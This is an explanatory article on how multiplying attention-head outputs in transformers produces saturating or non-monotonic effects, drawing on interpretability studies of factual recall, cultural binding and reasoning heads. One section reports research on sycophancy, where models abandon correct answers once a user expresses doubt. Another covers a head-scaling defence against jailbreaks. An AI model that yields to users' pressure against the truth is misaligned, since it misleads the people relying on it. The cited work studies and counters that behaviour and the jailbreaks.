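# Non-monotonic effects of scaling attention heads in transformers

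## Attention heads and what it means to scale one

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current large language models, contain attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier words of a text to later ones. To learn what a head does, researchers often scale it, which means multiplying its output by a number, and observe the model's behaviour. If a head helps the model recall facts, a larger multiplier ought to produce more correct facts, and over some range it often does. Past that range, the effect can level off, shrink or reverse. A curve that changes direction is called non-monotonic. Someone who tests only one large multiplier may conclude that a head hinders a behaviour it normally supports, so it matters whether the change in direction comes from the head, the rest of the network, or the way the experimenter measured the outcome.

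### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. At every position in the text it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still often study. It begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it without overwriting anything. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays available to all later layers, which can read, transform or amplify it, according to *From Detection to Refusal* (2026). Later layers can also cancel it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this to clear space in the stream.

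A layer consists of a set of attention heads that run in parallel (twelve in GPT-2 small), followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

The work of a head at position $t$ goes in steps. Learned matrices turn the stream at $t$ into a query, and the stream at every position up to and including $t$ into a key. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average a further set of vectors, the values, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. In a lightly simplified form of the notation in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026):

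$$a_t=\Big(\sum_{i\le t}A_{i}\,v_i\Big)W_O,\qquad A_{i}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, keys and values, $d$ is the dimension of the query vector, and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The head adds the vector $a_t$ to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that two separable computations produce this vector. The scores determine which positions the head attends to, and the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them.

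The MLP acts on each position separately. It passes the residual stream at that position through a nonlinear function and adds the result back. Because the function is nonlinear, doubling the input does not necessarily double the output.

Before the heads read the stream, and again before the MLP does, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Another follows the last layer. (Enlarging one head's output therefore shrinks everything else in relative terms, a complication that has its own section below.)

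The model multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Softmax, which heads also use to compute attention weights, turns the logits into probabilities. Experimenters often track a logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate answer minus that of another. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit can be split into one contribution per component, ignoring the last normalisation. This is called direct logit attribution, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose which heads to edit.

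### Multiplying the output

To scale head $h$ in layer $l$, the experimenter puts a multiplier $\alpha$ in front of its term in the sum:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \alpha\,a_{l,h} + \sum_{h'\neq h} a_{l,h'} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the residual stream after the layer and $m_l$ is the MLP's output. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the same equation for a group of heads that share one multiplier. They point out that it amounts to multiplying the matching part of the output matrix, so the change can live in the weights and cost nothing at run time.

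At $\alpha=1$ the model is unmodified. At $\alpha=0$ the head contributes nothing, so ablation is a special case of scaling. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a common variant that replaces the head's output with its average instead of zero, to avoid activations that never occur in normal use. At $\alpha=3$ the head adds three times its usual vector. At $\alpha=-1$ it adds the opposite of its usual vector, which changes the head's contribution twice as much as ablation does. When Su and colleagues set $\alpha$ to −1 for five heads of Gemma-2-2B that they had matched to the concept "French", the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85% to under 2%.

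The same team used multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 to improve a model's school mathematics and a multiplier of 10,000 to make a model repeat a concept, so the word "amplified" is not very informative without the multiplier. Conventions also differ between papers. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) multiply an activation by $1+\beta\alpha$, where $\beta$ sets the overall strength and zero means no change.

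The multiplier appears in front of only one term, but $m_l$ also depends on it, because the MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it. Every later layer depends on it too. Once the model starts to generate text, a changed token becomes part of the input for the next one, so even the scaled head's input changes.

### Four other interventions that go by similar names

Some experiments multiply a single attention weight. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024) gave models prompts that assert, for example, that Google developed the iPhone, and then had them complete the sentence "iPhone was developed by". In two heads of GPT-2 small, it multiplied only the weight from the last position to the false answer. It did this after softmax, so the other weights kept their values and the total was no longer 1. Multiplying the weight by $\alpha$ adds $(\alpha-1)A_i v_i W_O$ to the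 residual stream, which changes only what the head takes from that token. This is close to multiplying the head's whole output only if the head puts nearly all its weight on that token.

That difference may explain why two studies got different results. When Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened fact-supporting heads, they never got more than 20% factual answers, while Ortu and colleagues got roughly 50%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment by Ortu and colleagues and compared the two results. Campregher and colleagues suspect that Yu and colleagues multiplied the weights on all tokens, but Yu and colleagues do not specify this, and the two studies also used different models and prompts.

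A related method scales the contribution of a chosen group of tokens, such as those in a system prompt, to a head's output. Zeng and colleagues do this by multiplying those tokens' value vectors. Because the output is linear in the values, the contributions of all other tokens stay the same.

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, take a different route to a similar end. They studied heads that link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the associated group. For each prompt they computed a head's output normally, $o_{\text{normal}}$, and again with attention from the group's name to the item blocked, $o_{\text{KO}}$. They then used

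$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{normal}}-o_{\text{KO}})$$

with $\alpha$ from 0 to 3. Blocking happens before softmax, so the freed attention goes to the remaining tokens, and this has a consequence at high multipliers. Let $w$ be the share of attention that normally goes to the item, and $u$ the average value vector the head takes from it. The formula then works out to $\alpha w\,u + (1-\alpha w)\,o_{\text{KO}}$. With $w=0.4$ and $\alpha=3$, the item's part gets a weight of 1.2 and everything else gets −0.2. The head has begun to subtract the rest of what it normally copies, which multiplying the value vectors would never do.

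Multiplying the attention scores before softmax instead changes how the head distributes its attention across tokens. A factor above 1 sharpens attention, and a factor below 1 flattens it. (*Learning to Focus* (2025) uses the inverse of this factor, the temperature.) A lemma in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) shows that, as attention sharpens, a token gains weight if its score is above the current attention-weighted average score. This average rises as attention sharpens, so a token can gain weight at first and then lose it once the average passes its score.

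Softmax alone can make a token's share of attention rise and then fall as the scores are scaled up. For example, if one of twelve tokens has a score of 1.5, another has a score of 1 and the other ten have a score of 0, the second token gets 16% of the attention. Doubling the scores raises its share to 20%. Its share falls to 12% at four times the original scores and to 5% at six times, because the highest-scoring token then gets nearly all the attention.

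Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse the same trade-off for a whole layer. As a text gets longer, each softmax covers more scores and attention flattens, so several model developers multiply the scores by a factor $\beta$ that grows with the number of tokens $n$. To work out how fast $\beta$ should grow, they set $\beta=\gamma\log n$ in a simplified layer with no learned matrices, where every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity $\rho$. In the softmax total for one token, the token's own term is then $n^{\gamma}$, while the other tokens' terms add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The token's own term dominates once $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$.

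Below that threshold, every token receives roughly the average of all tokens, so they merge. Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer returns its input. For $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma=2$, and without a residual connection the similarity between tokens after one layer tends towards 1 below the threshold, is 0.8 at it, and stays at 0.5 above it. A residual connection reduces the merging. When similarities vary between pairs of tokens, a middle regime can appear in which each token attends to a few relevant others, which is presumably what a model developer wants.

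For random keys spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, found the same two failures on either side of a threshold that grows as $n^{2/(d-1)}$ rather than logarithmically. Both papers study a factor inside the softmax in idealised layers, and neither measures how trained models behave. Multiplying a head's output does not change that head's attention weights, so these results cannot explain a bend in an output-scaling curve unless the change affects the attention scores of later heads.

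Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Stoehr and colleagues compare it with scaling. Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h+\beta v$, so it can change both the direction and the size of the activation, while a multiplier can only stretch, shrink or flip it. A head that writes almost nothing on some prompt still writes almost nothing at $\alpha=3$, whereas a fixed steering vector is added at the same size on every prompt. Guardieiro and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, use "attention steering" to mean altering the scores to shift attention towards instructions, but here steering always means adding a vector to the stream.

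### The straight line to expect

Suppose a model has to choose between a right and a wrong answer. One head adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the right one, and the rest of the model adds 1.0. If nothing downstream reacts to the change, the logit difference is

$$L(\alpha)=1.0+0.5\,\alpha$$

That gives 1.0 with the head removed, 1.5 in the unmodified model, 2.5 at $\alpha=3$ and 0.5 at $\alpha=-1$. Below $\alpha=-2$, the model ranks the wrong answer above the right one. The value rises linearly with $\alpha$, however large $\alpha$ gets.

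In a very small model, scaling a head's output changes the logits linearly. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies models without MLPs. In the one-layer case, it writes the final residual stream as the starting vector plus the head outputs, and the logits as a linear projection of that sum. Larger models add normalisation, MLPs and later heads, any of which can respond to the scaled output. Multiplying a head's output therefore cannot by itself explain a non-linear change in the logit difference.

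The logit difference can depart from the line even at $\alpha=0$. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with a head whose direct effect on the correct answer is 0.5. Removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. In the example above, removing the head would then leave a logit difference of 1.3, where the line predicts 1.0. An experimenter who measured only $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ would draw a line with a slope of 0.2 and expect 1.9 at $\alpha=3$. Using the head's direct effect as the slope gives 2.5. Checking either prediction requires a measurement at $\alpha=3$.

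The choice of outcome measure also matters. With only two possible answers, a logit difference of $L$ gives the right one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$. The straight line above then becomes 73% at $\alpha=0$, 82% at 1, 92% at 3 and 99.8% at 10. This curve flattens even though contributions inside the model are only added together, but it cannot turn down with only two answers.

### Names for the shapes

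A dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology, plots a measured behaviour against the strength of an intervention. A monotonic curve never changes direction but need not be straight. A saturating curve is a monotonic one that gains less with each step as it approaches a ceiling. A threshold curve stays flat up to some strength and then moves. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use the contrast between a threshold and a straight line to ask whether a component switches on after damage or responds in proportion throughout. Two points on the curve are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

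A non-monotonic curve rises over one range and falls over another. Any fall from the peak that exceeds the measurement noise counts as non-monotonic. A drop below the curve's value at $\alpha=1$ is a stronger finding, because amplification has then made the behaviour weaker than in the unmodified model.

These labels hold only for the range that somebody tested. Floro and Benedetto sort their models into monotonic, mildly saturating and non-monotonic ones on the strength of logit measurements that stop at $\alpha=3$, and a curve still rising at 3 may turn at 6. Campregher and colleagues give a concrete case. When they multiplied single attention weights in GPT-2, the share of factual answers was highest at $\alpha=10$ and declined at larger values. A sweep that ended at 3 would have recorded a rise and nothing else. (The two multipliers act on different quantities, so 3 in one study and 10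 in the other are not comparable doses.)

Calling a curve non-monotonic requires evidence that it changes direction. Campregher and colleagues got nearly the same share of factual answers at scaling factors of 5 and 10, and those two points alone would fit a curve that had levelled off. The decline beyond 10 is what makes the curve non-monotonic. Detecting such a change also depends on the spacing of the tested values. Ortu and colleagues searched 2, 5, 10 and 100 and settled on 5, but that grid cannot locate a turn between 10 and 100.

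## What happened when researchers turned heads up

Turning a head up usually strengthens the behaviour the head supports, but each further step tends to add less. Clear reversals are rarer. Floro and Benedetto scaled a few heads in each of eight models by a range of multipliers. The behaviour weakened substantially at the top of the range in only two models, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and even there the reversal depends on how one measures the behaviour.

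### Cultural binding in eight models

The models answered multiple-choice questions from N4, a benchmark about cultural appropriation. One question asks whom a festival should pick to speak on Feng Shui: the Chinese person, the Caucasian American, or either. N4 counts the Chinese person as correct, but most models choose "either". When the topic is cryptocurrency trading, N4 counts "either" as correct. These labels are open to dispute, but the experiment doesn't depend on them being right because it tests how a model links a cultural item to a group.

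To isolate that link, Floro and Benedetto wrote 847 pairs of prompts about 66 cultural items. One prompt in each pair includes the group associated with the item, and the other puts an unrelated group in its place. For each prompt they computed

$$S=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}$$

where $c$ is the equal-treatment answer and $a$ and $b$ are the two groups. Binding strength is the average amount by which $S$ drops when the associated group is present. In Mistral-7B Instruct, for example, $S$ averages 6.43 without that group and 2.98 with it, so the binding strength is 3.45. (An $S$ of 2.98 still means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of "either".) Taking a difference removes any general tendency to choose option $c$, as long as that tendency adds the same amount to $S$ in both prompts.

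The researchers then searched for heads whose attention from the groups to the item distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. They used logistic regression with a penalty that favours small sets, and selected two or three heads per model, all in layers 7 to 16. They ran this search on the Instruct version of each model, which is further trained to follow instructions, and reused those heads in the base version.

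Blocking attention from the associated group to the item in these heads lowered binding strength by 9% to 23%. As a control, the researchers blocked the same attention in random heads from the same layers, with 100 draws for each Instruct model. The average change was close to zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the chosen heads.

The multiplier acts only on the part of a head's output that depends on this attention, so $\alpha=0$ is the blocked state and $\alpha=1$ is the unmodified model. The changes in binding strength, as percentages of its value at $\alpha=1$, were:

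| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | −23 | −9 | +8 | +9 |
| Mistral-7B base | −9 | −2 | +13 | +10 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | −13 | −5 | +5 | +7 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | −14 | −6 | +6 | +9 |
| Nemo-12B Instruct | −12 | −6 | +8 | +11 |
| Nemo-12B base | −17 | −11 | +4 | +3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | −16 | −5 | +2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | −14 | −5 | +9 | +2 |

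Four models' scores keep rising up to $\alpha=3$. The base versions of Mistral and Nemo drop by three points and one point, respectively, after $\alpha=2$, which Floro and Benedetto call mild saturation. Llama base loses seven of the nine points it had gained but still scores above its unmodified version, and Llama Instruct is the only model that ends below its unmodified score.

Floro and Benedetto count a curve as non-monotonic if it falls by more than five points between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$, or if it ends below the unmodified model. Llama Instruct falls by only four points, so it qualifies on the second criterion alone. The published values have no error margins, so it is hard to be confident that Llama Instruct's four-point fall is a different kind of effect from Mistral base's three-point dip.

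The effects are also small in absolute terms. Llama Instruct's unmodified binding strength is 0.98, so the curve goes from about 1.00 at $\alpha=2$ to 0.96 at $\alpha=3$. In Llama base, where binding strength starts at 0.049, the seven-point fall is about 0.003.

All eight curves flatten, which is perhaps more striking. Mistral Instruct gains 23 points between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, 8 points over the next step and 1 point over the last. Llama Instruct gains 16, then 2, then loses 4. A straight line through its first two values would have reached +32 at $\alpha=3$. In every model, the step from 2 to 3 adds less than the step from 1 to 2. The same loss of effect may therefore occur in all the models, but start early enough in Llama to become a decline. An explanation that applies only to Llama would not explain why the other six curves flatten.

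In a second control, Floro and Benedetto blocked attention to the item from the unrelated group, which should not weaken binding if the heads respond specifically to the associated one. This raised binding strength by 5.9% in Llama Instruct, almost three times the gain from doubling the signal from the associated group. Evidently, disturbing these heads can easily change binding strength by a few per cent. Floro and Benedetto ran both controls only with attention blocked, and never amplified random heads or the unrelated group's signal, so any disturbance of similar size could produce the four-point fall.

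### The same heads, judged by the model's answers

Floro and Benedetto also had the four Instruct models answer the original N4 questions and extended the sweep to $\alpha=5$. They measured differentiation accuracy (the share of cultural questions for which the model picked the associated group) and equal-treatment accuracy (the share of neutral questions for which it picked "either"). The table gives the change in each in percentage points, with differentiation first.

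| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −3.5 / +1.2 | +1.3 / −1.0 | +1.3 / −1.7 | +2.2 / −5.0 |
| Mistral | −4.5 / +0.1 | +2.6 / −0.4 | +2.4 / −0.8 | +3.1 / −2.2 |
| Gemma | −2.3 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −0.3 | +2.2 / −0.8 | +3.0 / −1.9 |
| Nemo | −2.2 / +0.1 | +1.6 / −0.6 | +2.2 / −0.6 | +4.2 / −2.2 |

Llama's differentiation accuracy holds steady between $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=3$, even though binding strength fell over that range, and is higher at $\alpha=5$. But Llama also gets more neutral questions wrong as $\alpha$ increases, and from $\alpha=3$ it loses more on those than it gains on the cultural questions.

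Both results can be right. Binding strength is the difference in $S$ between prompts that contain the associated group and prompts that do not. If amplification makes the model more likely to pick some group in both kinds of prompt, the difference can shrink even while the model picks the correct group more often. Llama's growing errors on neutral questions are consistent with this explanation. Confirming it would require the value of $S$ for each kind of prompt at each multiplier, but the published curve shows only the difference.

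Combining the two accuracies into one score, with the question types weighted equally, would again produce a non-monotonic curve in three of the four models. For Llama, the sum of the two changes from the unmodified model is +0.3 at $\alpha=2$, −0.4 at $\alpha=3$ and −2.8 at $\alpha=5$, although differentiation accuracy never falls and equal-treatment accuracy never rises as $\alpha$ increases. The sums for Mistral and Gemma also peak at $\alpha=2$, at +2.2 and +1.8, and decline to +0.9 and +1.1 by $\alpha=5$. Nemo's sum is still rising at $\alpha=5$.

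The base models' answers show no reliable pattern. Mistral base's differentiation accuracy rose by 2.2 points when Floro and Benedetto blocked the heads that are supposed to support differentiation. In Llama base, differentiation accuracy changed by less than a point at every multiplier above 1, even though binding strength fell.

Floro and Benedetto's tentative explanation for Llama is that its heads may do more to retrieve an association than to determine whether the model acts on it. They asked the models plain knowledge questions, such as which group is most associated with the Holi festival, and computed a knowledge score in the same way as binding strength. Blocking the heads in Llama Instruct lowered the knowledge score by 31% and binding strength by 16%, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio was 1.1 in Mistral Instruct, 1.0 in Nemo Instruct and 0.4 in Gemma Instruct. If the explanation is right,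 amplifying Llama's heads would supply more of the association without a matching increase in control over when to use it, so the model would start to differentiate on neutral questions too.

The base models fit this poorly. Mistral base has by far the highest ratio, 4.7, yet its curve dips by only three points, while Llama base, with a ratio of 2.5, dips by seven. Floro and Benedetto caution that a small binding strength can inflate the ratio, and binding strength is small in all the base models, so the mismatch is not decisive. It is also unclear what association the heads would retrieve for cryptocurrency trading, which N4 treats as a topic with no associated group.

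### A memory head with more effect in reverse

An earlier experiment found a large effect from turning a head down and a weak one from turning it up. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for Poland's capital. They counted how often the answer contained the city in the prompt (the in-context answer) and how often it contained the true capital (the memorised answer). They created 62,992 prompts by combining countries with false capitals.

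In Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 384 heads, the researchers calculated how much each head directly contributed to the difference between the two cities' logits. One head in layer 15, which they called a memory head, consistently favoured the memorised answer, while another in layer 19 favoured the in-context answer. They scaled the whole output of one head at a time by multiplying its value vectors, and chose the multipliers on 200 tuning examples before running the full set.

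The unmodified model gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorised answer 43% of the time. Turning the memory head down changed these shares to 86% and 4%. Turning it up raised the memorised share only to 50%. Turning up the in-context head raised the in-context share by 12 points and cut the memorised share by about 20 points. Turning up either head had a weak effect in the expected direction.

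Part of the contrast comes from the sizes of the multipliers. The upward multiplier was 1.5, while the downward one was negative. Yu and colleagues give it as −0.7 in one place and −1.5 in another. Measured from 1, the downward change was therefore between three and five times as large as the upward one. It still had more effect per unit, but the difference was much smaller than comparing 60 points with 7 suggests.

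Yu and colleagues multiplied the memory head by 1.5 because that value did best on the tuning examples. In the same model they multiplied the in-context head by 10, so they searched at least that far for one head. If they searched as far for the memory head, the memorised share stopped growing, or began to fall, not far above the head's normal strength, though the best multiplier alone cannot show which. The best upward multiplier for the memory head was 2.6 in Pythia-2.8b and 10 in GPT2-xl. Since 10 was also the choice for the in-context head in all three models, it was probably the upper limit of the search, and the curves for heads set to 10 may still have been rising there.

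The memorised answer may be hard to promote because MLPs store much of what a model knows, as evidence cited by Yu and colleagues suggests, so a stronger attention head might not be enough. They also found that the large downward effect came with a change in how the model phrased its answers. The number of answers beginning with "The capital of" followed by the country and "is" rose from 7,961 before the intervention to 57,440 after it, and 92% of the latter named the in-context city. The model had mostly started to copy the sentence in the prompt. Before the intervention, many of its answers had named neither city and just repeated the country, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The jump from 26% to 86% therefore reflects a switch to copying at least as much as a loss of memory.

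There were also differences between prompts that can't be seen in the averages. With the memory head turned down, the model favoured the in-context city about equally whether the country was common or rare in the training data. Turning up the in-context head raised the in-context share for rarer names, but hardly raised it when the false capital was a frequently mentioned city. A curve averaged over all prompts can therefore flatten because further scaling has no effect on some of them, even if it still affects the rest.

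Yu and colleagues then applied the same heads and multipliers, without retuning, to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains. One prompt attributes an Apple chip to Google and then asks who created it. The interventions made both memorised and in-context answers less common and invalid answers more common. From the memory head's weights, the team found that it mainly promotes place names, which would explain why a setting that worked for capitals did not work for companies or dates. The useful range of a multiplier can therefore depend on the subject of the prompts, even when the task looks the same.

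### Small gains from reasoning heads

Su and colleagues also report only the best multiplier for each model and omit the results for other multipliers. To find heads associated with reasoning, they averaged a model's internal activations over 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. They selected the five heads whose outputs were closest in direction to that average. A grid search gave a best multiplier of 1.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.2 for the base version of Gemma-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma.

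The test set has 1,319 questions, so Llama answered about 11 more correctly and Gemma about 31 more. The sampling error on a single accuracy near 85% is about one point, which is more than Llama gained. If the grid search used the same questions as the final test, choosing the best of several multipliers would also have inflated both gains. Performance on other tasks barely fell. On a test of common sense, Llama lost 0.08 points and Gemma gained 0.41, though Llama lost 1.8 points on one of two programming tests.

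Su and colleagues' result supports a weak benefit from mild amplification, with chosen multipliers close to 1. Stronger multipliers may well hurt accuracy, but the study doesn't show whether they do, because it reports no accuracy results for multipliers above the chosen values.

### Adding to a head's output

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested a range of intervention strengths on heads, but they steered the heads by adding a vector to their outputs instead of scaling them. They studied models that answer a question correctly and then switch to a wrong answer when the user expresses doubt. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the head's output whether the model would switch. The classifier's weights define a direction, and the team added a multiple of it to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate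 classifiers. A multiple of zero leaves the model unmodified, and negative multiples push it away from switching.

In Gemma-3-4B, steering attention heads at strengths between −10 and 10 had a fairly consistent effect on the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned. Negative strengths lowered the share and positive strengths raised it. The direction of the effect was less consistent outside that range. Steering the residual stream or the MLP outputs had less predictable effects, and the share did not change steadily with strength. This was true of the residual stream even though Genadi and colleagues could predict switching from it with up to 99.6% accuracy.

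At the chosen settings, steering the heads lowered the share of abandoned answers from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering them in a random direction, unrelated to sycophancy, raised the share to 45.1% in Gemma but lowered it to 42.7% in Llama, about a third of the improvement from the original steering. Floro and Benedetto's amplification results lack this kind of control, and the size of the random effect suggests how much it can matter.

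Because this experiment used steering rather than multiplication, the loss of consistency beyond ±10 does not establish whether multiplying the same heads would reverse the trend, or at what multiplier.

### Scaling harder and scaling more heads

An experimenter can strengthen an intervention by raising the multiplier or by applying it to more heads. An effect that peaks as the multiplier rises may not peak as the number of heads grows, and vice versa.

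Suppose five heads contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 to a logit difference, and nothing downstream reacts to changes in them. Doubling only the first head adds 0.5, doubling the first two adds 0.8, and doubling the first three adds 0.9. With four heads the gain falls to 0.8, and with all five to 0.5. The gain peaks at three heads even though each head's contribution changes linearly with its own multiplier. Researchers usually rank heads by relevance and start from the top, so some decline is to be expected once they reach heads that do not help.

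Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, measured a peak of this kind. Their method defends models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers that a model would normally refuse. It learns which heads to scale and by how much, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The multiplier for head $h$ in layer $l$ at position $t$ depends on the head's query vector there:

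$$\alpha_{l,h,t}=\exp\!\left[\log 5\cdot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_{l,h,t}\cdot w_{l,h}}{\sqrt{d}}+b_{l,h}\right)\right]$$

where $\tilde q$ is the query rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is its dimension, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Because the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier lies between 1/5 and 5. The method can turn a head up on one token and down on the next, and it acts only while the model processes the prompt.

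Obidov and colleagues trained it on 30, 60 or 120 examples, half of them harmful, and varied the share of heads it could scale. They then tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine types of attack. Without any defence, the models rejected 71% of these prompts on average. With it, the average percentages were:

| Heads scaled | 30 examples | 60 examples | 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
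| 1% | 77.6 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| 10% | 93.2 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| 20% | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 30% | 96.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| 50% | 95.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 95.8 | 96.7 |

The rejection rate peaked when 20% to 30% of heads were turned up and then declined, though it stayed more than 20 points above that of the undefended models. The share of harmless prompts that the models answered properly stayed between about 97% and 99%, so the decline in rejections made the models little more helpful.

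Overshooting is an unlikely cause of this decline, because Obidov and colleagues trained a new set of multipliers for each share of heads. With all heads available, the method could in principle have set the multipliers of the unhelpful ones to 1 and matched the result for 20%, but it evidently didn't find a solution that worked as well on new prompts. Overfitting is a plausible reason, since using more heads means learning more multipliers from the same few examples. Consistent with this, the decline is smaller when there are more training examples. From the peak to 100% of heads, the rejection rate drops by 4.3 points with 30 examples, 2.9 with 60 and 2.6 with 120.

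Obidov and colleagues also replaced the token-dependent multipliers with one fixed number per head. With 20% of heads and 30 examples, this lowered the average rejection rate from 96.6% to 82.9%. The best strength for a head seems to vary a good deal between contexts. If so, any curve for a fixed multiplier averages over tokens that would benefit from amplification and tokens that would not.

Genadi and colleagues steered different numbers of MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B while keeping the strength at −10. Accuracy after the user's challenge was 37.2% in the unmodified model, 41.5% with one layer steered, 38.4% with two and 36.0% with four, so the initial gain shrank and then became a loss. Accuracy on the first answer, before any challenge, also fell, from 51.8% to 41.5% with four layers, and the team found that steering several layers often made the text incoherent or repetitive.

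Nothing was relearned between these settings, so overfitting cannot explain this drop, though it might explain the one in AttentionSwitch. But four layers at −10 apply more total steering than one layer does, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using more layers from the effect of steering harder. Dividing the strength by the number of layers would keep the total roughly constant and test whether spreading an intervention across layers is itself harmful.

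## Overshooting at the output: a rival token takes the probability

Turning up a head can make a token less likely even while the token's logit keeps rising. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a token loses probability if other logits rise fast enough. Its probability can therefore rise and then fall even when every logit changes linearly with the head's scale.

### Three tokens on straight lines

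Let $s$ be the added strength of an intervention, with $s=0$ for the unmodified model. A neutral token has a logit of 3 at every strength. The target token, the one the experimenter tracks, has a logit of $1+s$. A rival token starts far behind but gains twice as fast, with a logit of $-3+2s$. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| s | Neutral | Target | Rival | Target's logit minus neutral's | Target's logit minus rival's |
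|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4 | −2 |

The target's probability rises to 0.58 and then falls back to its starting value, while its lead over the neutral token grows throughout. A model that always outputs its most probable token would output the neutral token below $s=2$, the target between 2 and 4, and the rival above 4.

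To get the general rule, write each logit as $c_i+m_i s$, where $m_i$ is its slope. The probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{c_i+m_i s}}{\sum_j e^{c_j+m_j s}}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\log p_i}{ds}=m_i-\bar m,\qquad \bar m=\sum_j p_j m_j$$

A token therefore gains probability as long as its slope exceeds $\bar m$, the average slope weighted by probability. This average also depends on $s$:

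$$\frac{d\bar m}{ds}=\sum_j p_j\,(m_j-\bar m)^2\ \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the slopes, which cannot be negative. More strength moves probability towards tokens with higher slopes, which raises the average slope. Once the average has passed a token's slope, it never drops back below it, so each token has at most one peak. Tokens with the highest slope only rise, and those with the lowest only fall. With only two tokens, neither has a slope in between, so a choice between two answers cannot produce a peak this way.

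In the example, the average slope is 0.12 at $s=0$, exactly 1 at $s=3$ and 1.88 at $s=6$. The target's slope is 1, so its probability peaks at $s=3$.

The position and height of the peak depend on the prompt. If the neutral token had a logit of 5 instead of 3, the target would peak at $s=4$ and reach only 0.33. A curve averaged over many prompts mixes peaks of different heights at different strengths.

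### Whether the behaviour has weakened

A falling token probability does not by itself show that a behaviour has weakened, because the rival token may express the same behaviour. Suppose the target is "computer" and the rival is "PC". Their combined probability rises from 0.12 at $s=0$ to 0.79 at $s=3$ and more than 0.99 at $s=6$, so the model becomes steadily more likely to name a computer. If the rival is instead a comma, the curve for "computer" is identical, but the model has largely stopped naming a computer by $s=6$.

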